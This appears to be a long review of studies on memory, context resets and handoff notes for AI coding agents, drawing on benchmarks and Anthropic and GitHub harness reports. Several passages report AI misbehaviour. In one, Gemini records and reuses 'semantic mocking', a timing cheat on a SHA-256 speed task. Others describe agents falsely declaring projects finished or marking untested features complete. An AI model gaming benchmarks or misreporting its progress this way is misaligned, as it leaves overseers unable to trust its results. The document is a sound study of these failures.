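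Yu and colleagues measured how common such failures are by extracting 1,787 design constraints from code review discussions and linking them to 495 issues. Across seven combinations of agent and model, only 33–50% of the patches satisfied all the constraints that applied to them. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to meeting the constraints. Language models judged whether the patches met the constraints, and they agreed with human experts in 81% of the cases sampled.

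Forgetting can't explain all of these violations, because the researchers took some constraints from the review of the change that fixed the issue, and an agent could not have learned those in an earlier session. Agents also violated constraints they had been given. When the researchers gave them the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches with a violation fell only from 37% to 31%. Most of the models also passed slightly fewer tests after revising.

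### Do agents follow what people write down?

The company in the running example could copy the programmer's complaint into its context file as "do not rename variables in old files". That line, unlike the original complaint, would remain after every reset, but the agent might not obey it.

Voria and colleagues examined code changes that agents had made in 268 real repositories with context files. They generated scripts to check whether the changes followed individual instructions, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. The average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54% of the instructions in every relevant change and never followed another 37%.

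These figures are rough. One of the researchers reviewed 94 of the scripts and found that 27 did not check their instruction correctly. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes. The researchers also did not compare these agents with ones that lacked the file, so it is unclear how many instructions agents would have followed without it. Gloaguen and colleagues saw better compliance, but mainly with instructions about which tools to use.

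A team can enforce some rules with software instead of relying on the agent to follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance reached 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Such checks work equally well for an agent with no memory. A check could require a changelog entry or flag renamed variables, but it would be much harder to write one that recognizes a design the team rejected last month.

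## Does memory of earlier tasks make agents succeed more often?

Persistent memory comes from the agent's own work, so it can include things that nobody chose to write in a context file in advance, such as the fix that failed last week or the command that finally ran the tests. If such memory makes agents succeed more often, discarding it leads to more failed tasks as well as higher token use.

### GitHub's test on working developers

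The strongest field evidence comes from A/B tests of Copilot Memory, in which some developers used Copilot with memory and others used it without. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports the results and explains the memory system's design.

The agent can call a tool to save a memory when it finds something likely to matter in later tasks. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a code change notices that the same version number appears in three files. It saves a note that the three must match because a mismatch can cause subtle bugs, along with the file and line where each appears. When a later session starts, the harness puts the repository's most recent memories in the prompt, and the agent checks the cited lines. If the code contradicts a memory, the agent saves a corrected version. If the memory is still accurate and useful, the agent saves it again,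 which restarts GitHub's 28-day timer.

GitHub tested the checking by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or non-existent code. The agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories.

In the A/B tests, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed code changes) when it had memory and 83% when it did not. They gave positive feedback on 77% of the code review agent's comments with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.00001).

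The share of pull requests that developers merged rose from 83% to 90%. GitHub calls this a "7% increase", but it is seven percentage points, or 8.4% in relative terms. The share that developers did not merge fell by about two fifths, from 17% to 10%.

A merge doesn't prove that the code was good, because the developer may have fixed it by hand first or missed a bug. But developers also judge whether a change follows the project's conventions, which automated tests mostly don't check, so memory could raise the merge rate without helping the agent pass more tests. GitHub was evaluating its own product, and it did not report how many developers or pull requests the evaluation covered.

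### The right memory and the retrieved memory

The results are weaker when researchers score an agent's code by running tests. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code attempt 1,100 tasks and kept the full records. They then gave agents 376 related tasks, which they found through developers' links between bug reports and pull requests.

The researchers compared several kinds of memory on 99 of the related tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without memory, the agent solved 26. With a short summary of the right earlier session, it solved 34. When it had to choose from the whole collection of summaries, it picked the right one for about a third of the tasks and solved only 22. With the full record of the right session, it solved 27. The full records averaged about 25,600 tokens, compared with 217 for the summaries. With two commercial memory systems, Mem0 and Supermemory,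 the agent solved 24 and 30 respectively.

The figure of 34 probably overstates how much memory of earlier work can help. In about 30% of the full set of 376 pairs, the same pull request resolved both tasks, so the agent may already have worked on the fix it needed. Across the full set, the right summary raised the success rates of five agent-model combinations by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory on tasks where it should have helped. It kept a task only if a lesson from earlier work in the same repository had raised the success rate of a reference model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which left 111 tasks from 90 repositories. Each lesson described a type of bug, its cause and the pattern of the fix. The study gave the same lessons to five other models. On three of those five, it also tested records that four memory systems had built from the repository's history, with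 each system selecting one record per task.

The table shows the results for those three models alongside those from the 99-task comparison by Zhu and colleagues. The third column gives the range across memory systems, including the agent's own choice of summary in the first row.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Memory the system selected | Right memory supplied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-ContextBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.3% | 22.2–30.3% | 34.3% |
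| VibeMemBench, GLM-5 | 55.0% | 49.5–57.0% | 57.4% |
| VibeMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.1% | 62.8–66.9% | 67.1% |
| VibeMemBench, Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 65.8–69.6% | 74.3% |

*VibeMemBench* tested twelve pairings of model and memory system, and eleven failed to beat the no-memory baseline. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant (a loss of 5.5 points for GLM-5 with Mem0), so the results do not show that memory usually did harm. The gains from the right lesson were not statistically significant, although all five models took fewer steps with it. The paper did not test any Claude or GPT models.

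In 69% of the 231 traced cases where a model did worse with a memory system than without one, the relevant history had reached the model, but the system had dropped the useful fix or buried it in raw transcript. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had solved one task in all four runs, but it never solved it when one system supplied a 334-line record about a different problem. With a one-line record from another system, it still solved the task all four times. Where a record seemed to contain distracting instructions, deleting them helped, but deleting the same number of random lines helped nearly as much, so the main problem was probably the amount of text.

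*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also found that short, general notes work better than raw records. Agents were given memories from other coding benchmarks, with nothing about the project at hand. With GPT-5 mini, general insights raised the average score over six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Raw records of commands raised the average to 53.4% but lowered the score on two benchmarks. The useful insights were mostly about how to work, such as checking a program's interfaces before editing and testing the result afterwards. A company could review a fixed set of such advice once and load it into every session, so an ephemeral-context design could get this gain too.

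### Tasks that memory rescues and tasks that it spoils

A small average effect can hide larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains and losses separately. It matched 555 target tasks with 4,869 earlier tasks from the same repositories and labelled each earlier task by how much it could help. Every earlier task was finished before developers proposed their fix for the target. SWE-ContextBench does not enforce this order, so its histories may include later work that reveals the answer.

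The researchers ran Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the 344 target tasks written in Python. They blocked access to search engines and public code sites because the agent often found the published fix there. Without any memory, the agent solved 93% of the tasks with unrestricted access and 73% with access blocked.

The researchers then tested five memory systems on two groups of tasks. The first group was the 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three trial runs. In fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of these. It solved an average of 39.9% with memory of related tasks only, and 38.8% when the history also included unrelated tasks. The best result was 42.6%, from Claude-Mem with a longer history.

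The second group was a sample of 50 tasks that the agent could usually solve. The agent solved 94.0% of these without memory, 94.9% with related history and 93.5% when the history also included unrelated tasks. A drop of half a point on 50 tasks could easily be chance. If we weight the two groups by their share of the 344 tasks, memory raised overall success by about 2.3 points with related history and by about one point when unrelated tasks were included.

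Chen and colleagues also read the records of failed runs on tasks that the agent always solved without memory, and found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the faulty decision. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, sometimes after finding the correct file. In other cases, the agent reused a solution whose assumptions did not fit the new task, changed more than it needed to, or kept to the remembered approach despite contrary evidence.

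Whether memory helps therefore depends heavily on how likely the agent is to succeed without it. In 42% of the comparisons in *VibeMemBench*, the model had already solved the task in all four runs without memory, so a retrieved record could lower its success rate but not raise it. In 64 other cases, the same record helped either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2.7 Code and hurt the other. The model that gained was the one that had done worse on the task without memory in 61 of those cases. Luck explains part of this pattern, because a model that scores badly by chance will tend to do better on any repeat. Even so, the pattern suggests that a harness should retrieve memories only when the agent is likely to fail.

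Results with more recent models are similarly mixed. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026) reports tests with GPT-6 Luna on household tasks in a text-based simulation. With the MIRIX memory system, success rose from 60.2% to 74.2% on tasks that involved cleaning an object and from 47.8% to 73.9% on those that involved heating one, but it fell on three other types of task. With ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores lessons from past attempts, the model did worse overall than without memory, both in this simulation and in a simulated online shop.

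### When the information is nowhere else

A coding agent without memory can still find most of what it needs in the code. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) uses tasks that require information available only from earlier sessions. For example, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund in one session, but the customer asks the agent not to process it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount. An automated check ensures that the amount appears nowhere in the new request or in the records the agent's tools can reach.

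Without memory, the agent failed all of these tasks. Stronger models did no better, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also scored zero in a smaller test. In the simplest version of the tasks, each type of memory raised success to at least 55%. On tasks that did not depend on earlier sessions, the agent succeeded 83–100% of the time without memory.

The zero results from how the researchers built the tasks, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are. They do occur in ordinary work, though, and the programmer's request to stop renaming variables is one example.

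Agents sometimes fail to act on correct information in memory. When a fact such as the refund amount had changed between sessions and the retrieved notes included the latest value, the agent acted on that value only 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes quoted the remembered amount and then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the customer's word was the only evidence for it. Mishra and Mishra point out that this may be sensible caution, though their test counts it as a failure.

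Much knowledge lies between these extremes, because an agent could rediscover it but only with effort. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. Each series has a hidden structure that an agent can learn only by working through the tasks. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database that has cryptic table names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars, depending on the table. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers the layout can answer later questions with very few queries, while one that starts fresh has to explore again each time.

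The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

normalized gain = (score with memory − score without memory) ÷ (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it, its gain is 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

Average gains ranged from 6.2% to 25.4% across the twelve combinations of model and memory method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, with the whole history kept in its context window. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple method outperforms dedicated memory systems, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 achieved almost exactly the same gain as the full history (20.2% and 20.1%), though a lower final score. A notepad that the model maintained itself gained only 7.8%. ACE, which updates a list of lessons after each task, gained 8.6% and cost more than three times as much to run as the full history.

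The benefit also varied by field. The best system clearly learned in sales forecasting and radio signal monitoring, but hardly at all in the software engineering tasks. This fits the small effects in the coding benchmarks, where an agent can usually look up the current state of the code.

### When a remembered fact is no longer true

Memory can do the most damage when a stored fact is out of date. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that has to pick the right tool for recurring tasks, where the right choice changes at some point without warning. After the change, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every old entry in use, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. A system that withdraws an entry after repeated failures succeeded on 95.0%. The results were almost the same in a repeat of the test with real files and software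 tools (20.3%, 29.8% and 95.0%).

These figures cover only the period after the reversal, and append-only memory did well while the facts were stable. The simulation used a fixed program instead of a language model, which might detect that a stored method had failed and try another. The experiment shows how memory can become worse than having no memory, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much a real agent's performance would drop.

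Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the probability that memory presents an outdated fact, η the probability that the agent follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does net harm when

ξη > b

If the agent receives outdated notes in 40% of tasks and follows them half the time, they cause failure in 20% of tasks. Memory is then worthwhile only if the correct notes raise success by more than 20 points.

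*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tested the same problem with language models operating simulated apps. In one example, the agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and stores it. Later the number passes to someone else, and an agent that relies on its memory pays a stranger.

Each task ran six times, and the researchers secretly changed the relevant data after the third run. After the change, the success rate of an agent with ordinary retrieval memory fell from 83.4% to 18.4%, while an agent with no memory succeeded 68.9% of the time. The agent with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, such as paying the wrong person, while the agent without memory took one.

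A third agent checked the facts behind each memory against the live app before using it. It succeeded 70.6% of the time after the change, also with one wrong action, and each success cost 26% less than for the agent with no memory. GitHub's citations work on the same principle. Checking an old answer often takes much less work than finding a new one, so an agent can avoid most stale facts without discarding the useful ones.

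The fall to 18.4% applies when the fact behind every task has changed. By a rough calculation, if the agent with no memory also succeeds 68.9% of the time when nothing has changed, unchecked memory is better on average as long as fewer than about 22% of tasks depend on a changed fact. But this calculation counts a payment to a stranger as no worse than any other failure. Where mistakes are hard to undo, unchecked memory could be a bad choice even if far fewer tasks depend on a changed fact.

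An agent can't check every memory against the code. If a programmer who once asked it not to rename variables later decides that renaming is fine, nothing in the code will show that the old note is out of date, so it matters whether the new instruction replaces the old one. Across three models, Mishra and Mishra found that systems that overwrite old values succeeded on 70–100% of tasks with updated facts, while systems that stored both old and new values and searched among them succeeded on 30–95%.

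### The cost of forgetting now and later

What a company loses today by discarding context depends on the memory system it could otherwise use, including that system's flaws. On coding tasks scored by tests, the loss is small, and discarding context sometimes improves results. The memory systems in these benchmarks changed success rates by about −5 to +7 points, and the averages in Chen and colleagues' experiments imply a benefit from memory of one or two points. GitHub's seven-point gain is at the top of this range. Its system stores short facts and checks them before use, which avoids two of the main causes of failure, but its figure measures merges rather than passed tests.

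How much agents are likely to lose in future by discarding context depends on how well memory could work. When researchers supplied the right memory, success on coding tasks rose by zero to eight points. Better systems should close some of the gap between what retrieval achieves now and those gains. They might exceed those gains, since the researchers supplied only a single lesson or summary and a good memory could combine many. In Asawa and colleagues' tests, the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, although nobody knows how much of the rest is achievable.

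Better models, however, reduce the benefit of memory for some tasks. A stronger model fixes more bugs unaided, so memory can help with fewer of them and has more chances to turn a success into a failure. But even a stronger model can't recover a refund amount or a programmer's preference that exists only in a deleted conversation.

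## What is lost when one long task is split across several context windows?

In most of the coding benchmarks described so far, an agent can complete each task without knowing about the others. Forgetting should do more harm when a session continues unfinished work. The agent may repeat a failed experiment, reverse an earlier decision or misjudge how much is left to do. Developers often have to split such work, because a job that lasts for days rarely fits into one context window.

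### How one session hands over to the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift. A summary of the post under the same title lists the failures Anthropic saw. Some agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway through and left broken, undocumented code. In some later sessions, the agent saw that a lot already worked and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) adds duplicated work to the list.

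Anthropic's solution was a handoff through files, which works as follows:

1. The first session builds none of the product. An "initializer" agent turns the user's request into a list of features. It also sets up a Git repository, which records every saved version of the code, along with a progress file and a script that prepares the working environment.
2. Each later session starts with an empty history. A coding agent reads the progress file and the Git history to find out what earlier sessions did.
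3. The agent picks one unfinished feature from the list and builds it.
4. It tests the feature by operating the program in a web browser, as a user would, and marks it as passing if it works.
5. It commits the code, which saves a new version with a description, and updates the progress file for the next session.

According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the feature list for a copy of Anthropic's chat site claude.ai had more than 200 entries, and the initializer marked all of them as failing. An agent that starts a session with 60 features working can therefore see that about 140 still fail, which makes it harder to conclude that the project is finished. Building one feature per session makes the agent less likely to run out of context halfway through a feature. If the agent does break something, it can return to the last working version in the next session. Anthropic stored the list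 in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk.

The coding agent loses the conversation at every reset but keeps the plan, the code and its own record of what it has done. KC and Budathoki's experiments with interrupted tasks suggest that such a record can save the next session a lot of work. An ephemeral-context design would pass on much less. Anthropic's harness shows that an agent can work well across many resets if it writes a good handoff, but it doesn't show that an agent could do so without one.

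### Why Anthropic added resets and then removed them

A harness can also deal with a full context window by compaction. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) explains why its engineers first chose resets instead. Models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills, for reasons the next section covers. Some also start to wrap up their work early when they believe they are close to the limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety".

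Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this habit so strongly that compaction alone did not produce good results on long tasks. After compaction, the agent continues the same session with a shorter history, so the habit can persist. A reset gives the agent a clean start, if the handoff contains enough for the new session to continue the work. Anthropic therefore considered resets essential for that model.

Anthropic's report lists three drawbacks of resets but gives no figures for any of them. The first is orchestration complexity, because developers need software that ends one session, starts another and passes the right files between them. The second is token overhead, which presumably comes from writing the handoff, reading it and reopening files. The third is latency, since all of this makes the user wait longer. A reset may still use fewer tokens overall than letting the history grow, because the harness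 no longer resends the old conversation at every step. But compaction provides much of the same saving without starting a new session.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early. Anthropic dropped resets from the harness and ran each agent as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, saying that the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

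These are engineers' observations from building a handful of applications. In the report, when Anthropic asked for a program for making retro video games, the full harness with Opus 4.5 cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent. This difference doesn't measure the cost of resets, because the harness no longer used them. The extra money paid for a second agent that planned the product, a third that tested it, and repeated rounds of correction. The user could play the resulting game, whereas the single agent's game did not respond to any input.

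Opus 4.6 made another part of the original design unnecessary. Anthropic stopped dividing the work into single features, and the coding agent still worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. Both changes follow from the report's principle that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone. A developer who discards context mid-task to make an agent work better may lose that reason with the next model, and would then need a separate one, such as safety, to keep the resets.

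### What a harness can safely throw away

Much of what fills a context window is easy to get back. In *Context engineering*, a guide for developers, Isabella He (2026) of Anthropic has Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare eight species used in ageing research. The agent reads a document of about 41,000 tokens on each species, takes notes and writes a comparison. By the end, the documents make up 96% of the 335,279 tokens in the context. Everything the agent wrote, including its notes, comes to about 12,000 tokens, or less than 4%.

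The example uses unusually long documents, but in many coding sessions the agent also reads far more than it writes. In a 200,000-token window, the example run would have stopped after three of its five model calls unless the harness removed something. If the harness deletes an old document from the context, the agent can open it again. He calls this kind of deletion tool-result clearing and considers it one of the safest ways to recover space.

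Compaction is riskier because it also summarizes what the agent and the user said. According to He, a summary should preserve goals, decisions and major discoveries, but it loses the exact wording and the order of events. A detail may turn out to matter only after the summary has left it out. Safety instructions can disappear this way too, as a later section discusses.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports that context editing, which clears old tool results from the window, improved performance by 29% on an internal test of complex searches. It also reports a 39% improvement when context editing was combined with Anthropic's memory tool.

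About three quarters of the 39% gain therefore came from deleting text. Adding memory raised performance by only about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08), so the 39% is not a good estimate of what an agent loses without memory. In a separate test of 100 rounds of web search, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the window filled up. Anthropic doesn't give the scores behind the percentages, so it is unclear how many more searches succeeded.

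Another approach is to make deletion reversible. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic points out that it is hard to predict which parts of a conversation later steps will need, and that permanent decisions about what to keep can cause failures. Its hosted service therefore stores a complete log of the session outside the context window, and the harness can retrieve any part of it, such as the events just before an action. This reduces the risk of losing something important, but it also makes a reset less effective as a safety measure, because a new session with access to the log could recover every conclusion that the reset removed from the window. An ephemeral-context design would have to delete the log or block access to it.

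### Erasing an agent's experience halfway through

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an agent keeps its work on a task but forgets everything else about it. The evaluation, AutoResearchEval, gave seven models 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as training a model, speeding up a program or writing fast code for graphics processors. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution, which the agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve through repeated experiments. An automated checker scores the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting solution and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, for 756 runs, and the full evaluation cost about $100,000 in model use. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739.

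For the memory test, the researchers took runs at about their midpoint and continued each one in two ways. In the first, the agent simply carried on. In the second, they restarted the agent with an empty history, deleted its notes and removed all the comments from its code. Both agents had the same solution to improve, and the researchers compared the next version that each one committed:

benefit of experience = score with experience − score after erasure

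The comparison covers the 32 tasks for which every model had a later version to compare. Six of the seven models did worse on average after erasure. Of those six, LongCat-2.0 lost the most, 0.145 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and Opus 4.7 lost the least, 0.036. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost substantially more than Opus 4.7.

Kimi-K2.7-Code scored 0.013 higher when its context was erased, but only because a few of the agents that kept their context committed unfinished work, which scored zero. Keeping context helped all seven models on more tasks than it hurt, including Kimi, which it helped on 17 tasks and hurt on 10.

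Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger models depend less on experience because they can propose a good solution without it. Opus 4.7 did score highest at finding productive directions early in a run. Kimi is an exception, since it was among the weaker models overall but lost nothing on average.

The losses were measured only in the first version after the erasure. The researchers stopped there because an agent that keeps working may rediscover what it has lost, which would hide the effect. With hours left, the agent might catch up completely, but the experiment did not measure how much time and how many tokens that would take. The test was also harsher than an ordinary reset because the agent got no handoff. For most long tasks, the loss in the final result is probably smaller than these figures.

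### Dead ends and bad ideas

In some runs, the agent returned to approaches it had already found to work poorly. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to speed up a sorting program. Before the midpoint, it had learned that sorting numbers one byte at a time in several passes scored poorly, and it had moved on to a better idea. After its context was erased at the midpoint, it went straight back to the poor method. While working on a program that renders images by tracing rays of light, the same model returned to an optimization that several rounds of experiments had shown to bring little improvement.

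In other runs, the agent still had the right idea but lost the details that made it work. LongCat had found good settings for fine-tuning an image model, but after the erasure it searched again and chose worse ones. When writing code for a calculation used inside language models, Gemini came up with the same overall plan with and without its experience, but after the erasure it couldn't recover the exact parameters that had made its code fast.

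A short handoff note could have prevented much of this loss. A warning about the sorting method takes one line, and a list of settings takes a few more. An agent that can read such notes should therefore lose much less than the agents in this experiment did, even if its whole conversation is discarded.

Sometimes, however, remembering earlier work misled the agent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried the stronger of two algorithms for a cryptographic calculation, measured it as slow and abandoned it. The agent that remembered this stayed with the weaker algorithm, while the agent without the memory tried the stronger one again, implemented it correctly and overtook the first. In a task that involved flipping bits in a neural network, GLM-5.2 kept refining the approach it had already chosen. After its memory was erased, it switched to a more aggressive version of the same idea and got a clearly better result.

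An ordinary handoff might have made the cryptography case worse, because "the stronger algorithm is slow" is the kind of finding an agent should write down. A more useful note would say that the agent had tried the algorithm only once, so a later session could decide whether to test it again. When progress stalls, a team could also run a second agent without the notes and keep whichever solution scores higher. This gives the team a fresh start without losing the first agent's experience, but the team pays for both runs.

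### Lessons from one task to the next

Li, Yang and colleagues also tested whether an agent benefits from experience with a different task. They chose one source task from each of four categories. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its own best run on that task, covering what had worked, what had failed and what might apply elsewhere. The model then attempted each of 19 other tasks three times, using the lessons from that task's category. The table shows how its scores changed compared with three attempts without lessons.

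| Model | Change in average score | Change in best of three |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |

Kimi's average also rose, while LongCat's fell. LongCat had lost the most when the researchers erased its experience of its current task, yet lessons from another task did not help it. The two tests measure different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but an agent's experience seems more reliably useful within a task than between tasks.

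DeepSeek gained the most, mainly because it stopped scoring zero. Without lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. The lessons were to check the task's constraints, verify results and go back to an earlier version when a change made things worse. This advice isn't specific to any project, so an ephemeral-context design could use it, as it could use the general insights that Kim and colleagues tested.

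Specific tactics transferred less well. Opus 4.7 had learned on its source task to save time by caching, or storing results for reuse. It then spent six rounds applying this to a program that compares pieces of text. Most inputs differed from one another, so there was little to reuse and the caching only added work.

Gemini wrote down and carried over a way to cheat that it called "semantic mocking". On a task that measured how fast a program could compute SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint, it calculated the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored answer once the timing began. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster. If we count this as no improvement, Gemini's average change in best score over the 19 tasks falls from +0.003 to about −0.03.

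This resembles what the Alignment Forum commenter predicted, that cheating would spread through agents' notes before any hidden ambition did. It is a single case, and the lessons passed only once, from one task to another. A reset without the lessons file would have prevented this transfer, though the model might have rediscovered the trick. A reviewer could also have deleted just that entry, but "semantic mocking" sounds harmless enough that a busy person might have left it in.

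The form of the experience also mattered. Opus, GPT-5.5 and GLM gained an average of 0.035 from their lessons files. When they could instead look through all the files from the source task, their average score fell by 0.007. LongCat did not benefit from GLM's lessons, and GLM lost its gains when it used LongCat's lessons instead of its own.

### Why keeping the full history is not enough

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, found that agents often don't do well on work that depends on earlier sessions, even when they have the complete record of those sessions. Forgetting is therefore not the only difficulty. Their benchmark, MemoryArena, has 701 tasks with an average of about seven sessions each. In one task, for example, the agent buys a camera and in a later session has to choose a lens that fits it. Other tasks involve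 planning a group holiday, searching the web with more and more conditions, or working through a chain of mathematical or physical results.

The main tests gave GPT-5-mini, a small model, different ways of carrying information forward. With the full history in its context window, it completed 16% of tasks on average across the five types. It completed 12–14% with each of five dedicated memory systems, and 17–20% with each of four systems that searched the earlier records for relevant passages. It completed no holiday plans with any method.

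The best method depended on the task. In the web searches, where the record of one session could exceed 120,000 tokens, the agent succeeded 6% of the time with the full history and 28% with a simple keyword search of it. In the shopping tasks, it chose the right product in 58% of sessions with the full history and an average of 41% with the dedicated memory systems. A shopping agent needs exact details of earlier purchases, and a memory system that condenses the record may lose them.

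Memory also took time. The agent needed an average of 74 seconds per session with the full history, 90–107 seconds when it searched the records and 99–133 seconds with a dedicated memory system. The main comparison did not include an agent without memory, so it doesn't show how much worse the agent would have done without it. Larger and newer models may make better use of the history.

### Training agents to take notes

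Models have had little training in deciding what to write down, which is part of the difficulty. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on long tasks in shopping, coding, web research and machine learning. Before each context reset, the agent had to write a short file describing the state of its work. It could also keep other notes as ordinary files, which it read with the same commands it used for everything else. The researchers rewarded it for completing the task, with no separate reward for good notes.

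Training raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 54.4%. Connecting the untrained model to the memory system Mem0 raised it only to 19.7%. Some of the improvement from training must have come from practice at the tasks, but when the researchers excluded note-taking from what the agent learned, success reached only 21.1%. When they trained it with the short handoff file but no other notes, success reached 41.8%.

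To test directly how much the notes contributed, they then copied runs of the trained agent just after the first reset and emptied the saved files in some of the copies. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points. In the shopping tasks, where later purchases depended on earlier ones, it fell by 29.4 points. When the agent instead received notes from a different task of the same type, average success fell by 11.5 points.

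This experiment gives the section's best estimate of how many fewer tasks an agent completes after a reset without a handoff, because the researchers let each run continue to the end. They tested a small model that had learned to rely on its notes, so the drop might be smaller for a stronger model.

Good notes did not make up for weak programming. On the coding tasks, 94 of 128 runs needed at least one reset, and the agent wrote handoff notes and read them back every time. It solved only 12 of those 94 tasks, compared with 22 of the 34 that fitted into one context window. Harder tasks take longer and are therefore more likely to need a reset, so the resets did not necessarily cause the difference. Of all the failed runs, 62% ended with a finished change that did not pass the tests, and most of the others ran out of steps.

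The same group used a different kind of training in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026). A larger model judged every token that the small model wrote, including its notes, and the small model learned from those judgments. The small model's average success rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, while the larger model reached 76.0%. The researchers had changed the tasks and tools, so these figures are not comparable with those in the first paper.

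The gain largely disappeared when the researchers left the text of the notes out of the training. When they left out the same number of random tokens instead, success hardly changed, at 63.3%. The small model had evidently gained most from learning what to write down. The training also raised its success by 6.9 points on each of two outside benchmarks, one for command-line work and one for software engineering.

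In both papers, the notes last for only one task. A company could therefore use an agent trained in this way and delete its notes whenever a task ends. The agent would keep what it needs to finish the current task, and the company would lose only information that might have helped with later ones. For Opus 4.7 in AutoResearchEval, that information made almost no difference to the average score. This works best when tasks have a clear end. An agent that looks after a repository for a month may close a bug report every hour, but it never finishes the job, and the programmer's request not to rename variables applies across all of those reports.

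## Why does a long history make models work worse?

Discarding context can help an agent as well as hurt it, because language models tend to perform worse as their context grows. Engineers call this long-context degradation, or "context rot". Length alone reduces performance, and so do passages that resemble the facts the model needs, guesses the model made before it had enough information, and earlier mistakes that remain in the history. A real session usually contains all of these at once, so researchers have built artificial tasks that separate them.

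### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether a long prompt makes models perform worse even when they can find everything they need. They took short problems that models usually solve, split each one into the facts and the question, and put filler text between the two. They placed the facts at the very start because Nelson Liu and colleagues had shown in 2024 that models make the worst use of information in the middle of a long prompt. In a separate test, Du and Tian's team asked the model to copy out the facts and the question, and accepted only an exact copy.

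When the input was extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, still copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

The filler consisted of essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it, which left the distance between the facts and the question as the only difference from the short version. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's success rate on short programming problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, and the rate for Mistral 7B, another small model, fell from 34.8% to 26.9%. Accuracy also fell when the blank spaces came before the facts and the question followed directly, so distance doesn't explain the whole drop.

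Models may work worse with a long history because of their training data. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that shorter texts are more common in that data, so models have less practice at connecting words that are far apart. It describes the result as a gradual loss of precision.

Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, 3 on programming and 1 on multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on maths.

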